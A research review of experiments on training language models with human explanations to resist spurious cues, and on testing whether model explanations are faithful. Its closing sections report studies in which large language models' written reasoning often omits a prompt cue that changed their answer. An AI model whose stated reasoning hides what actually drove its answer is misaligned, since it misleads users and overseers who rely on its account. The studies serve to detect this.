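RoBERTa scored below 65% after training on 5,000 sequences without explanations. When it retrieved the most relevant explanations from other training examples and used them as input along with each new sequence, it scored above 98%. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. Explanations can help far more than extra labeled examples if they contain information the model lacks and the model can find the relevant ones. The same method brought no improvement on *e-SNLI* or on two datasets about relations between people and things.

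Hase and Bansal also tested Camburu's hope that explanations can steer a model away from a spurious correlation. In the training data, they made the irrelevant pair always agree with the relevant one, and gave RoBERTa explanations that named only the relevant pair. On new data, where the irrelevant pair agreed only half the time, accuracy was about 75%, so the explanations had not made the model rely on the relevant pair alone. A model would get this score by answering 1 whenever either pair pointed to 1, which is right for all the sequences labeled 1 and half of those labeled 0.

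More surprisingly, these explanations also failed when the two pairs were unrelated in training, even though explanations that listed both pairs led to more than 99% accuracy in that setting. The researchers point out that a person would understand the two named numbers as an instruction to count them, whereas RoBERTa received only two more numbers at the end of a sequence. It had to learn from the labels what an explanation was for. The task was artificial, and the model read explanations instead of writing them, so the result doesn't settle what training on *e-SNLI* does. But the *e-SNLI* explanations also give reasons why a label is right without specifying how the model should use them, and the predict-and-explain loss doesn't specify this either.

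## Whether training on explanations makes models more robust

After Camburu, researchers tested whether explanations make models rely less on shortcuts. They used challenge sets or planted shortcuts in the training data, and their results range from large gains to small losses.

One reason is that they used explanations in different ways. Hase and Bansal distinguish three roles. An explanation can be a target, which the model learns to write, or an input, which it reads before answering. It can also be a prior, which makes training favor some parameters over others, like the penalty on irrelevant features. In any of these roles, an explanation can supply knowledge that the model lacks, or it can specify the task further and so indicate which of several possible models is right. The second matters more for shortcuts, because a model that knew more about films could still judge reviews by their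 punctuation.

### Explanations after the answer

Alexis Ross, Peters and Marasović, who also counted the suspect features in SNLI, ran the broadest test. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to output a label followed by a free-text explanation. The training data contained every example twice, once with the explanation and once without, because models trained only on examples with explanations had done worse in early trials. The researchers compared these models with others trained on labels alone, using between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI examples with five random seeds, and up to 7,598 examples of a commonsense task with ten seeds. In all, they trained more than 700 models.

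For NLI, they tested the models on HANS, on pairs that people had edited to change the label, and on the Hard examples from SNLI. They also made a subset of only 333 SNLI test examples, in which every feature with a *z* above 2 pointed to a wrong label.

The table shows how explanations changed accuracy, in percentage points, after training on 1,000 SNLI examples. The second number in each cell comes from a control in which the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they no longer explained their examples.

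| Model | SNLI test | Edited pairs | HANS | Hard | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, smaller | +0.2 / −4.7 | +1.0 / −5.6 | +1.0 / −0.2 | −0.2 / −5.6 | +1.4 / −4.4 |
| GPT-2, smaller | +1.1 / −2.0 | +0.8 / −2.5 | +1.4 / +1.0 | +0.6 / −3.7 | +3.6 / 0.0 |
| BART, larger | +1.1 / −0.6 | +1.8 / −2.1 | +0.4 / +0.9 | +1.6 / −1.8 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| T5, larger | +0.3 / −0.7 | +0.6 / −0.2 | −1.1 / +3.0 | −0.1 / −0.8 | −0.4 / −2.6 |

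Genuine explanations helped BART and GPT-2 a little. The gains call for caution because they are small, and two points on the last test amount to about seven examples. The shuffled explanations lowered most of the scores, so the benefit did not come just from giving the models more text to write. HANS is an exception but uninformative here. With 1,000 training examples, the larger BART scored 50.2% without explanations, which is what a model gets by always answering "entailment".

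With more training data, explanations began to lower some robustness scores for every model except the larger BART, including accuracy on the Hard examples and on examples with misleading features. The smaller BART also did worse on HANS. Explanations made both T5 models do worse on HANS with any amount of data, although they narrowed the larger T5's gap between easy and hard examples when it had at least 5,000 training examples.

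Larger models usually gained more, or lost less, than smaller ones of the same family. This did not hold across families, so parameter count alone doesn't predict the effect.

On the commonsense task, the larger BART and GPT-2 generally improved, while the other models tended to get worse with the full training set. Most of the improvements on hard examples were no bigger than their standard errors. The researchers found only 43 suspect features in this dataset, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, and they suggest that explanations may matter less where there are fewer shortcuts to learn.

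Across all the NLI settings, the effect of explanations on the HANS test also correlated only weakly with their effect on the edited pairs, at 0.27.

Writing the label first limits what explanations can do. The probability that a model gives to a label and its explanation splits into two parts:

log *p*(label, explanation | text) = log *p*(label | text) + log *p*(explanation | text, label)

Ordinary training also maximizes the first part, and a shortcut raises it as much as before. As in Camburu's predict-and-explain design, explanations can affect the predicted label only through parameters that both parts share.

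The content of the explanations also mattered. For the commonsense questions, people wrote "positive" explanations of why the right answer is right, "negative" ones of why the other answers are wrong, and longer texts that combined the two. With 1,000 examples, the larger BART scored 48.3% without explanations. Positive explanations raised this by 2.2 points, negative ones lowered it by 4.1, and combined ones lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations to the maximum length of the positive ones did not eliminate the drop in score.

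Ross and colleagues think explanations help more when they stay close to the topic of the right answer. If the answer is "pet store", a positive explanation discusses pet stores, and a negative one discusses parks and rugs. Negative explanations gave lower accuracy than positive or combined ones for all four models in this experiment. Combined explanations did slightly better than positive ones for GPT-2, so neither of those two types was best for every model.

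### Explanations before the answer

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, reversed the order by training models to write an explanation and then a label. They also planted spurious correlations in the training data by choosing which examples to include. For NLI, which they reduced to two labels, they might select 500 entailments that were longer than the median and 500 non-entailments that were not. Length then predicted every label in the training set, although the sentences were unchanged. The other cues were a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts, which a person would struggle to notice. The 500 test examples followed the original distribution.

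The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). In each cell, the first number is for training on labels alone and the second is for training with explanations. The last column is the correlation between the model's answers and the cue, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the answers follow the cue exactly.

| Task | Accuracy, no planted cue | Accuracy, average over four cues | Correlation with the cue |
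|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 91.6 / 89.2% | 71.4 / 84.4% | 0.49 / 0.18 |
| True and false claims | 84.2 / 85.0% | 69.1 / 79.1% | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| Offensive posts | 79.0 / 75.0% | 67.9 / 70.4% | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Which sentence makes sense | 97.0 / 95.6% | 91.9 / 91.7% | 0.14 / 0.10 |

Explanations helped most where the model relied heavily on the cue without them. They raised NLI accuracy by 13 points but made almost no difference on the last task, where the cue had done little damage. They didn't always stop the model from relying on a strong cue. When length indicated which posts were offensive, accuracy was 50.4% without explanations and 53.4% with them, both close to chance.

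Ludan and colleagues used the same explanations regardless of the cue, so they didn't have to tell the model which cue to avoid. This is an advantage over most debiasing methods.

The order may explain part of this success. With the explanation first, the probability splits differently:

log *p*(explanation, label | text) = log *p*(explanation | text) + log *p*(label | text, explanation)

During training, the model reads the human explanation before it predicts the label. In *e-SNLI*, a network could infer the label from the explanation alone about 97% of the time, so a spurious cue can add little once the model has the explanation. The cue can still help the model write the explanation, for example by showing whether to write "implies" or "does not imply". But most of the words in an explanation depend on what the sentences say. A model that has learned to write explanations well has therefore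 also learned much of what it needs to predict the label. Ludan and colleagues did not test this account directly.

This account does not easily explain another of their experiments, in which they replaced each explanation with one from a different example that had the same label. The replacements contained nothing about the sentences they accompanied, so a model could use the cue to choose the wording without doing any worse. Yet they raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the NLI and claims tasks, compared with 10.3 for proper explanations. The researchers suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the model from the cue.

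In this experiment, the average correlation with the cue on claims was misleadingly low with irrelevant explanations, at 0.12 compared with 0.25 with proper ones. One of the three correlations was −0.43, meaning that the model tended to give the opposite of the answer the cue suggested, and this partly offset the other two, 0.46 and 0.32. Ignoring the signs, the average was 0.40.

Smaller models gained less from explanations. The smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained 1.8 points on average when there was a cue, compared with 6.9 for the largest. Without a cue, explanations lowered its score by 13.2 points, probably because it wrote bad ones. The version with 13 billion parameters gained 95% as much as the largest. The smaller BART and T5 models relied less on the cue after training with explanations, but were no more accurate overall.

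Explanations written by GPT-3 worked nearly as well as human ones. Given ten human examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote the rest of the explanations. These raised accuracy by 8.3 points on claims and 10.1 on NLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. People therefore don't have to explain every example, but the method still requires correct labels.

The size of the gains is uncertain. The paper reports an accuracy of 76.0% in one place and 85.8% in another for what appears to be the same condition, GPT-3 trained on NLI labels with the present-tense cue. This difference of almost ten points suggests that single runs on 1,000 examples can be unreliable.

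### How strong a cue has to be

In the main experiments, no training example contradicted the cue, so the labels alone could not show whether the task was to judge entailment or to measure length. The explanations supplied that information. Training examples that contradicted the cue would also supply some of it.

Ludan and colleagues tested this with one cue on NLI. Training with explanations did better than training on labels alone only when the correlation between the cue and the label was above about 0.8. If the labels are equally common and half of the examples have the cue, then:

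correlation = 2 × (share of examples that follow the cue) − 1

A correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of the examples follow the cue and 10% contradict it. The exclamation mark in the film reviews, which matched 95% of the labels, would have a correlation of 0.9.

Single words in real data usually correlate with the label far more weakly than this. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses, 90% of those are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The word strongly predicts contradiction when it appears, but its correlation with the label across the whole dataset is only about 0.12. Real datasets contain many such words, and together they can predict the label much more often. Ludan and colleagues suggest studying several weak cues at once in future work. Their large gains therefore don't show that explanations would remove the ordinary artifacts of SNLI.

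*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports its best results when spurious correlations are strong. On three datasets with spurious features, its method of training with reasons did better on clean test data than both training without explanations and penalizing the model's gradients, across different amounts of training data.

### Explanations in a prompt

People can put explanations in a large model's prompt without training it. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the model had to produce an explanation and a label for a new example. In most of the NLI tests, the solved examples came from *e-SNLI*. The researchers compared the human explanations in *e-SNLI* with ones that ChatGPT wrote after seeing one human explanation for each label.

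| Model | Average, none | Average, human | Average, ChatGPT | HANS, none | HANS, human | HANS, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 50.3% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 59.8% | 59.3% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Vicuna, 30 billion | 61.4% | 59.8% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 60.3% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
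| GPT-3.5 | 62.4% | 66.2% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

The averages cover eight challenge sets and two ordinary tests. Human explanations raised the average for only two of the five models and lowered accuracy on HANS for four. ChatGPT's explanations raised both the average and HANS accuracy for every model.

The examples suggest that this is because some human explanations in *e-SNLI* only repeat the premise and hypothesis, which can't help a model identify how they are related. When given human explanations, Zephyr often just joined the two sentences. For "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her", it wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not. When given ChatGPT's explanations, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicted the premise.

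Explanations that people prefer don't necessarily help a model. Three of four human judges preferred ChatGPT's explanations to those in *e-SNLI*. But the explanations ChatGPT wrote without seeing human examples lowered the average for four of the five models. He and colleagues attributed this to the explanations' length. When they asked for shorter ones, Mistral's average rose from 46.4% to 56.2%.

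The explanations also had to match their examples. GPT-3.5 did worse when ChatGPT's explanations were swapped between examples than when it had no explanations. Ludan and colleagues had found a small benefit from irrelevant explanations, but they always took the replacement from an example with the same label. Swapping explanations between examples with different labels can produce a prompt in which the explanation supports one answer and the label gives another.

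Held-out accuracy would have been a poor guide to how robust these prompts were. An alternative method fills the prompt with training examples that resemble each new question. For GPT-3.5, the best version of this method raised accuracy on SNLI from 71.9% to 77.4% but lowered the average on the NLI challenge sets from 61.4% to 59.5%. Using ChatGPT's explanations raised SNLI accuracy less, to 75.5%, but raised the challenge average to 69.8%.

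Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, examined single words to find the cause of the improvement. Some words strongly predicted the right answer when a model gave only a label, but became uninformative when it also had to generate an explanation. This supports the idea that explanations weaken superficial cues, at least single-word ones.

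### Marking the words that matter

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, by Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), trains BERT to give more attention to words that appear in the human explanation, without training it to generate explanations itself.

Take the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the explanation that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Leaving out common function words, the explanation matches "dog" and "swims" in the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Each of these four words gets a target weight *d* of ¼, and all others get 0. If *a* is the attention that BERT actually gives to a word, the loss becomes:

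loss = cross-entropy + λ × average over the chosen heads of [sum over all words of (*a* − *d*)²]

BERT computes several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel, and the researchers supervised three of them. A head that put all its weight on "sleeping", a known giveaway for contradiction, would have a penalty of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Spreading the weight evenly over the four words reduces the penalty to zero. The penalty pushes the model to use the premise, although attending to a word doesn't determine what the model does with it.

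The researchers used the full SNLI training set and 25 seeds.

| Test | Labels only | With guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI, Hard | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 31.81% | 31.41% |

Models trained with shuffled target weights were less accurate on SNLI, its Hard subset and MultiNLI than models trained the ordinary way, so the content of the explanations mattered. The gains from unshuffled weights are reliable on these three datasets, but the gain on HANS is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

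It is less clear that the method weakened shortcuts in particular. The gain on Hard examples is twice the overall gain, but the model's error rate there was also twice as high. The error rate fell by about 4% in relative terms both on Hard examples and overall, as it would if the model had just become slightly better at NLI in general.

Stacey and colleagues also tested an adapted version of LIREx, a system that generates explanations for each label. It raised SNLI accuracy by 1.02 points, left the Hard score almost unchanged and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 0.85 points. Using the same explanations to guide attention gave a smaller gain on SNLI but better results elsewhere.

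Extractive rationales can restrict a model more severely. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested models in which one network selects part of the text and another predicts the answer from that part alone. If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, the sentence can't affect the answer. Like Jia and Liang, the researchers added a distracting sentence to each test example. The table shows scores before and after the addition for BERT with the whole text, a selector trained only on labels, and the same selector trained on human rationales as well.

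| Task | Whole text | Selected text | Selected text, human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

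Chen and colleagues conclude that selecting text makes models more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less. A user would probably care more about the final score. By that measure, selecting text helped a lot on beer reviews and somewhat on fact checking, made little difference on MultiRC, and hurt on SQuAD and hotel reviews.

The models had to rate hotel reviews for cleanliness, and the added sentence could be "My car is dirty." The selector picked the word "dirty" or "clean" in such sentences 98.5% of the time. It had learned which words usually matter for cleanliness, but not that they have to describe the hotel.

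Human rationales made the drops larger, almost entirely by raising scores on ordinary text. The two selectors scored about the same when the distracting sentence was present, so the larger drops are weak evidence against learning from people. On MultiRC, however, the selector trained on human rationales included the distracting sentence 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the other. It may have learned to look for sentences that resemble the question, since the sentences people mark often do, and so did the distracting ones.

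Training the selector to ignore irrelevant text worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the selector for choosing them. On fact-checking tests with a distracting sentence added, this raised the score of the selector trained without human rationales from 82.6 to 87.0, even though the distracting sentence was much closer to the topic than the random ones used in training.

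### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Use of the explanation | Training examples | Parameters | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | written after the label | 1,000–100,000 | 140–774 million | natural |
| Ludan and colleagues | written before the label | 1,000 | 110 million to 175 billion | planted |
| Stacey and colleagues | guides attention | about 550,000 | 109 million | natural |
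| He and colleagues | included in the prompt | 8 per prompt | 7 billion or more | challenge sets |

The evidence on model size is the most consistent. Ross and colleagues and Ludan and colleagues both compared models of different sizes within a family, and both found that larger models benefited more. A model gains little from writing explanations if it writes them badly. Size predicted the benefit less well in the prompting experiments, where human explanations helped the 7-billion-parameter Mistral but harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

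Ross and colleagues changed the amount of data while keeping the method the same, and the amount clearly mattered. This may be because a larger dataset contains more exceptions to each shortcut, so fewer wrong rules fit the labels. Explanations would then add little, but learning to write them would still take up part of the training. This would also explain why Ludan and colleagues found a benefit only when exceptions were rare. But explanations don't always do harm when data is plentiful, because guided attention brought small gains on the full SNLI dataset.

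Explanations also may not help when the labels fit more than one rule, as RoBERTa's failure on Hase and Bansal's artificial task showed. GPT-3 had a better chance of using its explanations because they were ordinary sentences, of a kind found in its pretraining data.

The effect of the order of the explanation and the label is the least certain. In theory, there is good reason to expect explanations to help more when they come before the label, but none of these experiments compared the two orders on the same model, data and cue. Ross and colleagues put the label first because earlier research had found that this improved task performance after fine-tuning. That is a reasonable choice for accuracy, but it may have removed the main way an explanation could make a model more robust.

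Many of today's language models write long reasoning before they answer, and in this respect they resemble Ludan and colleagues' models more than Ross and colleagues'. But people wrote at least the first ten explanations that GPT-3 learned from, and these gave reasons that people considered relevant. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not favor such reasons over others that lead to the same answer. The results for GPT-3 may therefore not carry over to models trained this way.

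### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could take three sizes of one pretrained model and train each on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples from *e-SNLI*. Each combination would need five kinds of training: labels alone, explanations after the label, explanations before the label, and each of those two orders with the explanations shuffled among examples that have the same label. The data could come in four versions, one with only natural correlations and three with an added cue that 80%, 90% or 100% of the examples follow. With five seeds for each of the 180 settings, this would take 900 training runs, somewhat more than Ross and colleagues carried out.

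If order is the main cause, explanations before the label should help more than explanations after it, even with 100,000 examples and no planted cue. If the main cause is that the labels don't settle whether to learn the cue or the intended task, the benefit of either placement should shrink as exceptions to the cue accumulate. A few extra runs could separate the effect of the number of exceptions from the effect of their share, since a cue has 100 exceptions whether it holds for 90% of 1,000 examples or 99.9% of 100,000.

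The researchers should also train the models on label-only copies of the examples, as Ross and colleagues did, and then have the explanation-first models answer some test questions without an explanation. If these models still resist the cue, training has changed how they process the text. Otherwise, the benefit depends on writing the explanation before each answer.

HANS would be a poor main measure for so many settings because its results vary widely between runs. Ravuru and Srivastava found a standard deviation of 9.8 points for lexical overlap. With five runs per setting, the difference between two averages would then have a standard error of 9.8 × √(2/5), or about 6 points, far more than most of the effects that Ross and colleagues measured. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 190 runs of each method. The planted cues produced effects of ten points or more in GPT-3,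 so they are a better choice for the full comparison. HANS could be kept for a few settings with many more runs.

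## Whether a model's explanation shows what it relied on

If a review classifier relied on an exclamation mark but its explanation cites praise for the acting, the user gets no warning that the classifier will fail on angry reviews that end in "!". An explanation therefore has to be faithful to justify a user's trust. Camburu acknowledges in her thesis that explanations that argue correctly for an answer can reassure users but may not reflect how the model reached it. Training on explanations sometimes makes models a little more robust, but it doesn't make the explanations they generate faithful.

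### Changing a cue

Asking people to rate explanations only measures how plausible they are, so researchers test faithfulness by experiment. They ask a model a question and record its answer. Then they add a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again. If the answer moves to B, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Over many questions, the score is:

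score = (answers that moved to the suggested one, with an explanation that mentions the cue's influence) / (all answers that moved to the suggested one)

*CRoS* (2026) applies this test only to questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and every cue points to a wrong answer. Otherwise, some of the model's own mistakes would look like effects of the cue. The questions are also open-ended, because a model can pick the suggested answer by chance in a multiple-choice test.

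Chance can affect the score considerably, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If 9% of a model's answers change between two runs without a cue, and these changes are spread evenly over three other options, then 3% of the answers move to any given option by chance. If 15% move to the suggested option when the cue is present, about a fifth of those changes are due to chance, so even a perfectly faithful model would score only about 80%.

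The test covers one cue at a time, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the rest of the explanation is faithful. Researchers also have to think of the cue in advance, as they do with a challenge set.

### Contradictory explanations

Free-text explanations allow another test, which is to look for cases where a model contradicts itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with the best explain-then-predict model from *e-SNLI*. Their method has four steps:

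1. Train another network to work backwards, producing a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation.
2. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it. A program does this by deleting "not", or by moving the content into a formula that belongs to another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each of these statements to the backward network, together with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
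4. Give the model the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

In one case, the premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

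The method found 1,044 contradictions starting from the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set. Several hypotheses often led to the same two explanations, so there were only 540 distinct pairs of explanations. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." At that rate, about 443 of the 540 contradictions would be realistic, which is 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The researchers also searched for contradictions by hand three times and found none, so a user who reads a few explanations is unlikely to notice the problem.

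The true number could be higher, because the method counts only exact matches with a limited list of statements. It could also be lower, because the manual check covered whether the hypotheses were realistic but not whether the explanations conflicted. One published example pairs "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" with "A man is a prisoner". These conflict as claims about what the premise establishes, but a man who is not necessarily a prisoner may still be one.

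A contradiction also doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model may have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and not in the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, but its reasoning would be bad. Camburu and colleagues conclude only that at least one of the two faults, unfaithful explanation or bad reasoning, is present. Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a classifier that relies on exclamation marks could cite the acting every time.

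### Words that could not have mattered

Camburu's thesis suggests comparing a model's free-text explanation with the results of an outside method such as LIME, which may be less prone to the model's own biases. This helps only if the outside method is faithful, so *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) tested LIME and two other methods that rank the words in a text by importance. The other two are SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output on average, and L2X, which trains a network to select the words that reveal the most about the output.

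To tell when an explanation method is wrong, researchers have to know which words the model did not use. Camburu and colleagues chose a model that rates beer reviews in two stages. One network selects some of the words, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. But an unselected word could still affect the rating by changing which other words the model selects. For instance, the model might select only "very" whenever a review contains "very good" and then give the top rating, in which case "good" would have influenced the rating without being selected.

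To exclude such cases, the researchers gave the model the selected words as if they were a whole review, and kept the original review only if the model selected all of them again. This ensured that removing every other word left the rating unchanged. They also required at least one selected word to be clearly relevant, meaning that removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These conditions left a small part of the data. For aroma ratings, the conditions excluded 72% of the reviews and then 58% of the rest, leaving about 12%.

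In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of reviews in which the method ranked an irrelevant word first. The second is the percentage in which it ranked any irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.24 / 24.39% | 14.79 / 32.08% | 2.92 / 13.93% |
| SHAP | 4.74 / 16.81% | 4.24 / 13.53% | 2.65 / 9.20% |
| L2X | 6.58 / 28.85% | 12.95 / 31.61% | 12.77 / 29.83% |

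For one rating of a beer's palate, meaning how it feels in the mouth, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", but L2X ranked it below 13 others. L2X's top four words were "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing". People asked to judge this explanation would probably have approved of it, since "taste" and "mouthfeel" seem like sensible grounds for a palate rating.

Some of the errors by LIME and SHAP occur because both methods estimate a word's effect across many versions of a text with other words removed, while the test is about what the model used in one complete text. The paper illustrates the difference with a made-up program for rating films. The program outputs 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives 0.9 to "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and "nice" plays no part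 in that score.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, one adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each word raises the output when it arrives. Only three words matter here, so there are six orders to consider. "Nice" raises the output by 0.7 in the three orders where it comes before "good", by 0.1 where it comes between "good" and "very", and by nothing in the two where it comes last:

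value of "nice" = (3 × 0.7 + 0.1 + 2 × 0) / 6 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives about 0.42 for "good" and 0.12 for "very". So the correct Shapley values rank a word the program did not use above one it needed. They accurately describe how the program behaves on similar texts, but they would mislead a user who wants the reason for this rating.

LIME and SHAP beat L2X on most measures, although the researchers had designed the test for methods like L2X. They think L2X's main weakness is that the user has to tell it how many words to select, and in practice nobody knows the right number.

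### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also train a model on a shortcut and test whether an explanation method finds it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to some of the training texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, it did so only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. On test texts containing the planted words, models trained this way were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on ordinary data got 50%. The models trained on the shortcut must therefore have used the planted words, so a faithful method should rank those words first.

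The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. Each cell lists the results for the single word, the word that needs a second one, and the ordered pair, in that order. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the slope | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Slope × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
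| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The slope measures how quickly the model's output changes as the numbers that represent a word change. The second method multiplies the slope by those numbers, and it found every planted word in the LSTM but only 29% of them in BERT. Each word has many slopes, one for each of its numbers, and the way they were combined also affected the results. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares worked almost perfectly for BERT, but averaging them reduced the score to between 0.34 and 0.46 across the datasets, presumably because positive and negative slopes cancelled out.

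LIME was more dependable, but it too did worse when the shortcut involved two words. In BERT classifiers of toxic comments, it found all the words that worked as shortcuts alone but only 59% of those that needed a second word. Its success with the newsgroup headers is therefore weak evidence that it can find more complicated shortcuts. Highlighting words is also a poor way to show some shortcuts. If a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats the premise, every repeated word might be highlighted, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

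### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but a user checking a new model generally does not know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some classifiers on pictures in which a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) appeared with one of the labels. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures made the model predict that label more than 85% of the time.

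Heat maps of the important pixels usually highlighted the tag when it was visible in an X-ray of a hand, but they also highlighted it for models that ignored it. Maps for models that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical and near 0 means unrelated. Maps for normal models still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could wrongly reject a sound model. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

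The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend using dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, people who had received no warning gave both the normal model and the model with a shortcut a median score of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median for the model with the shortcut fell to 3, which is closer to indecision than to rejection. One kind of explanation also lowered the normal model's median to 3.

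Telling people about possible shortcuts made a clear difference for only one method, TCAV, where the median for the faulty model was 2. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so it is useful for confirming a suspicion. In the earlier experiment with wolves and huskies, explanations made students much more suspicious, but snow in the background is easy to see and recognize as irrelevant.

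Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information that people can't see. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model it was looking at, using only the model's explanations. When the shortcut was a small square in simple artificial images, the classifier was 80% accurate with heat maps and 89% with lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also tell the two kinds of model apart on many images that did not contain the square.

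This shows that an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to notice. But the classifier learned from models that the researchers had already labeled as relying on that shortcut, and nobody has such labels for a shortcut they haven't thought of. Both studies used images, so their numbers may not apply to highlighted text.

### Written reasoning in large language models

Many large language models write out reasoning before an answer, and this reasoning looks like an explanation of how they reached it. Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023 that such reasoning is systematically unfaithful, because a cue in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied text selection) extended the test to models trained to reason at length.

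Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The cue was a professor's opinion, a tag in the question's formatting that gave an answer, or black squares marking an option. They had each model give its most likely output instead of a random one, to reduce chance changes. When an answer moved to the suggested option, the reasoning did not mention the cue at least 80% of the time. For the tags and black squares, the figure was close to 100%. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, and its judgments matched theirs 80% of the time.

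They mainly argue that omitting a cue can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, and what it does include may still have influenced the answer. To test this, they took reasoning that had left out the cue and replaced it with three dots. If the answer then changes, the reasoning influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in about 60% for one model in the experiment with black squares. In a different test, which trained a model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time, results for the same model were higher, at 50% or more throughout.

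They also generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the cue would mention it. If *c* of the *n* responses that followed the cue mention it, the chance is:

1 − (number of ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* that omit it) / (number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*)

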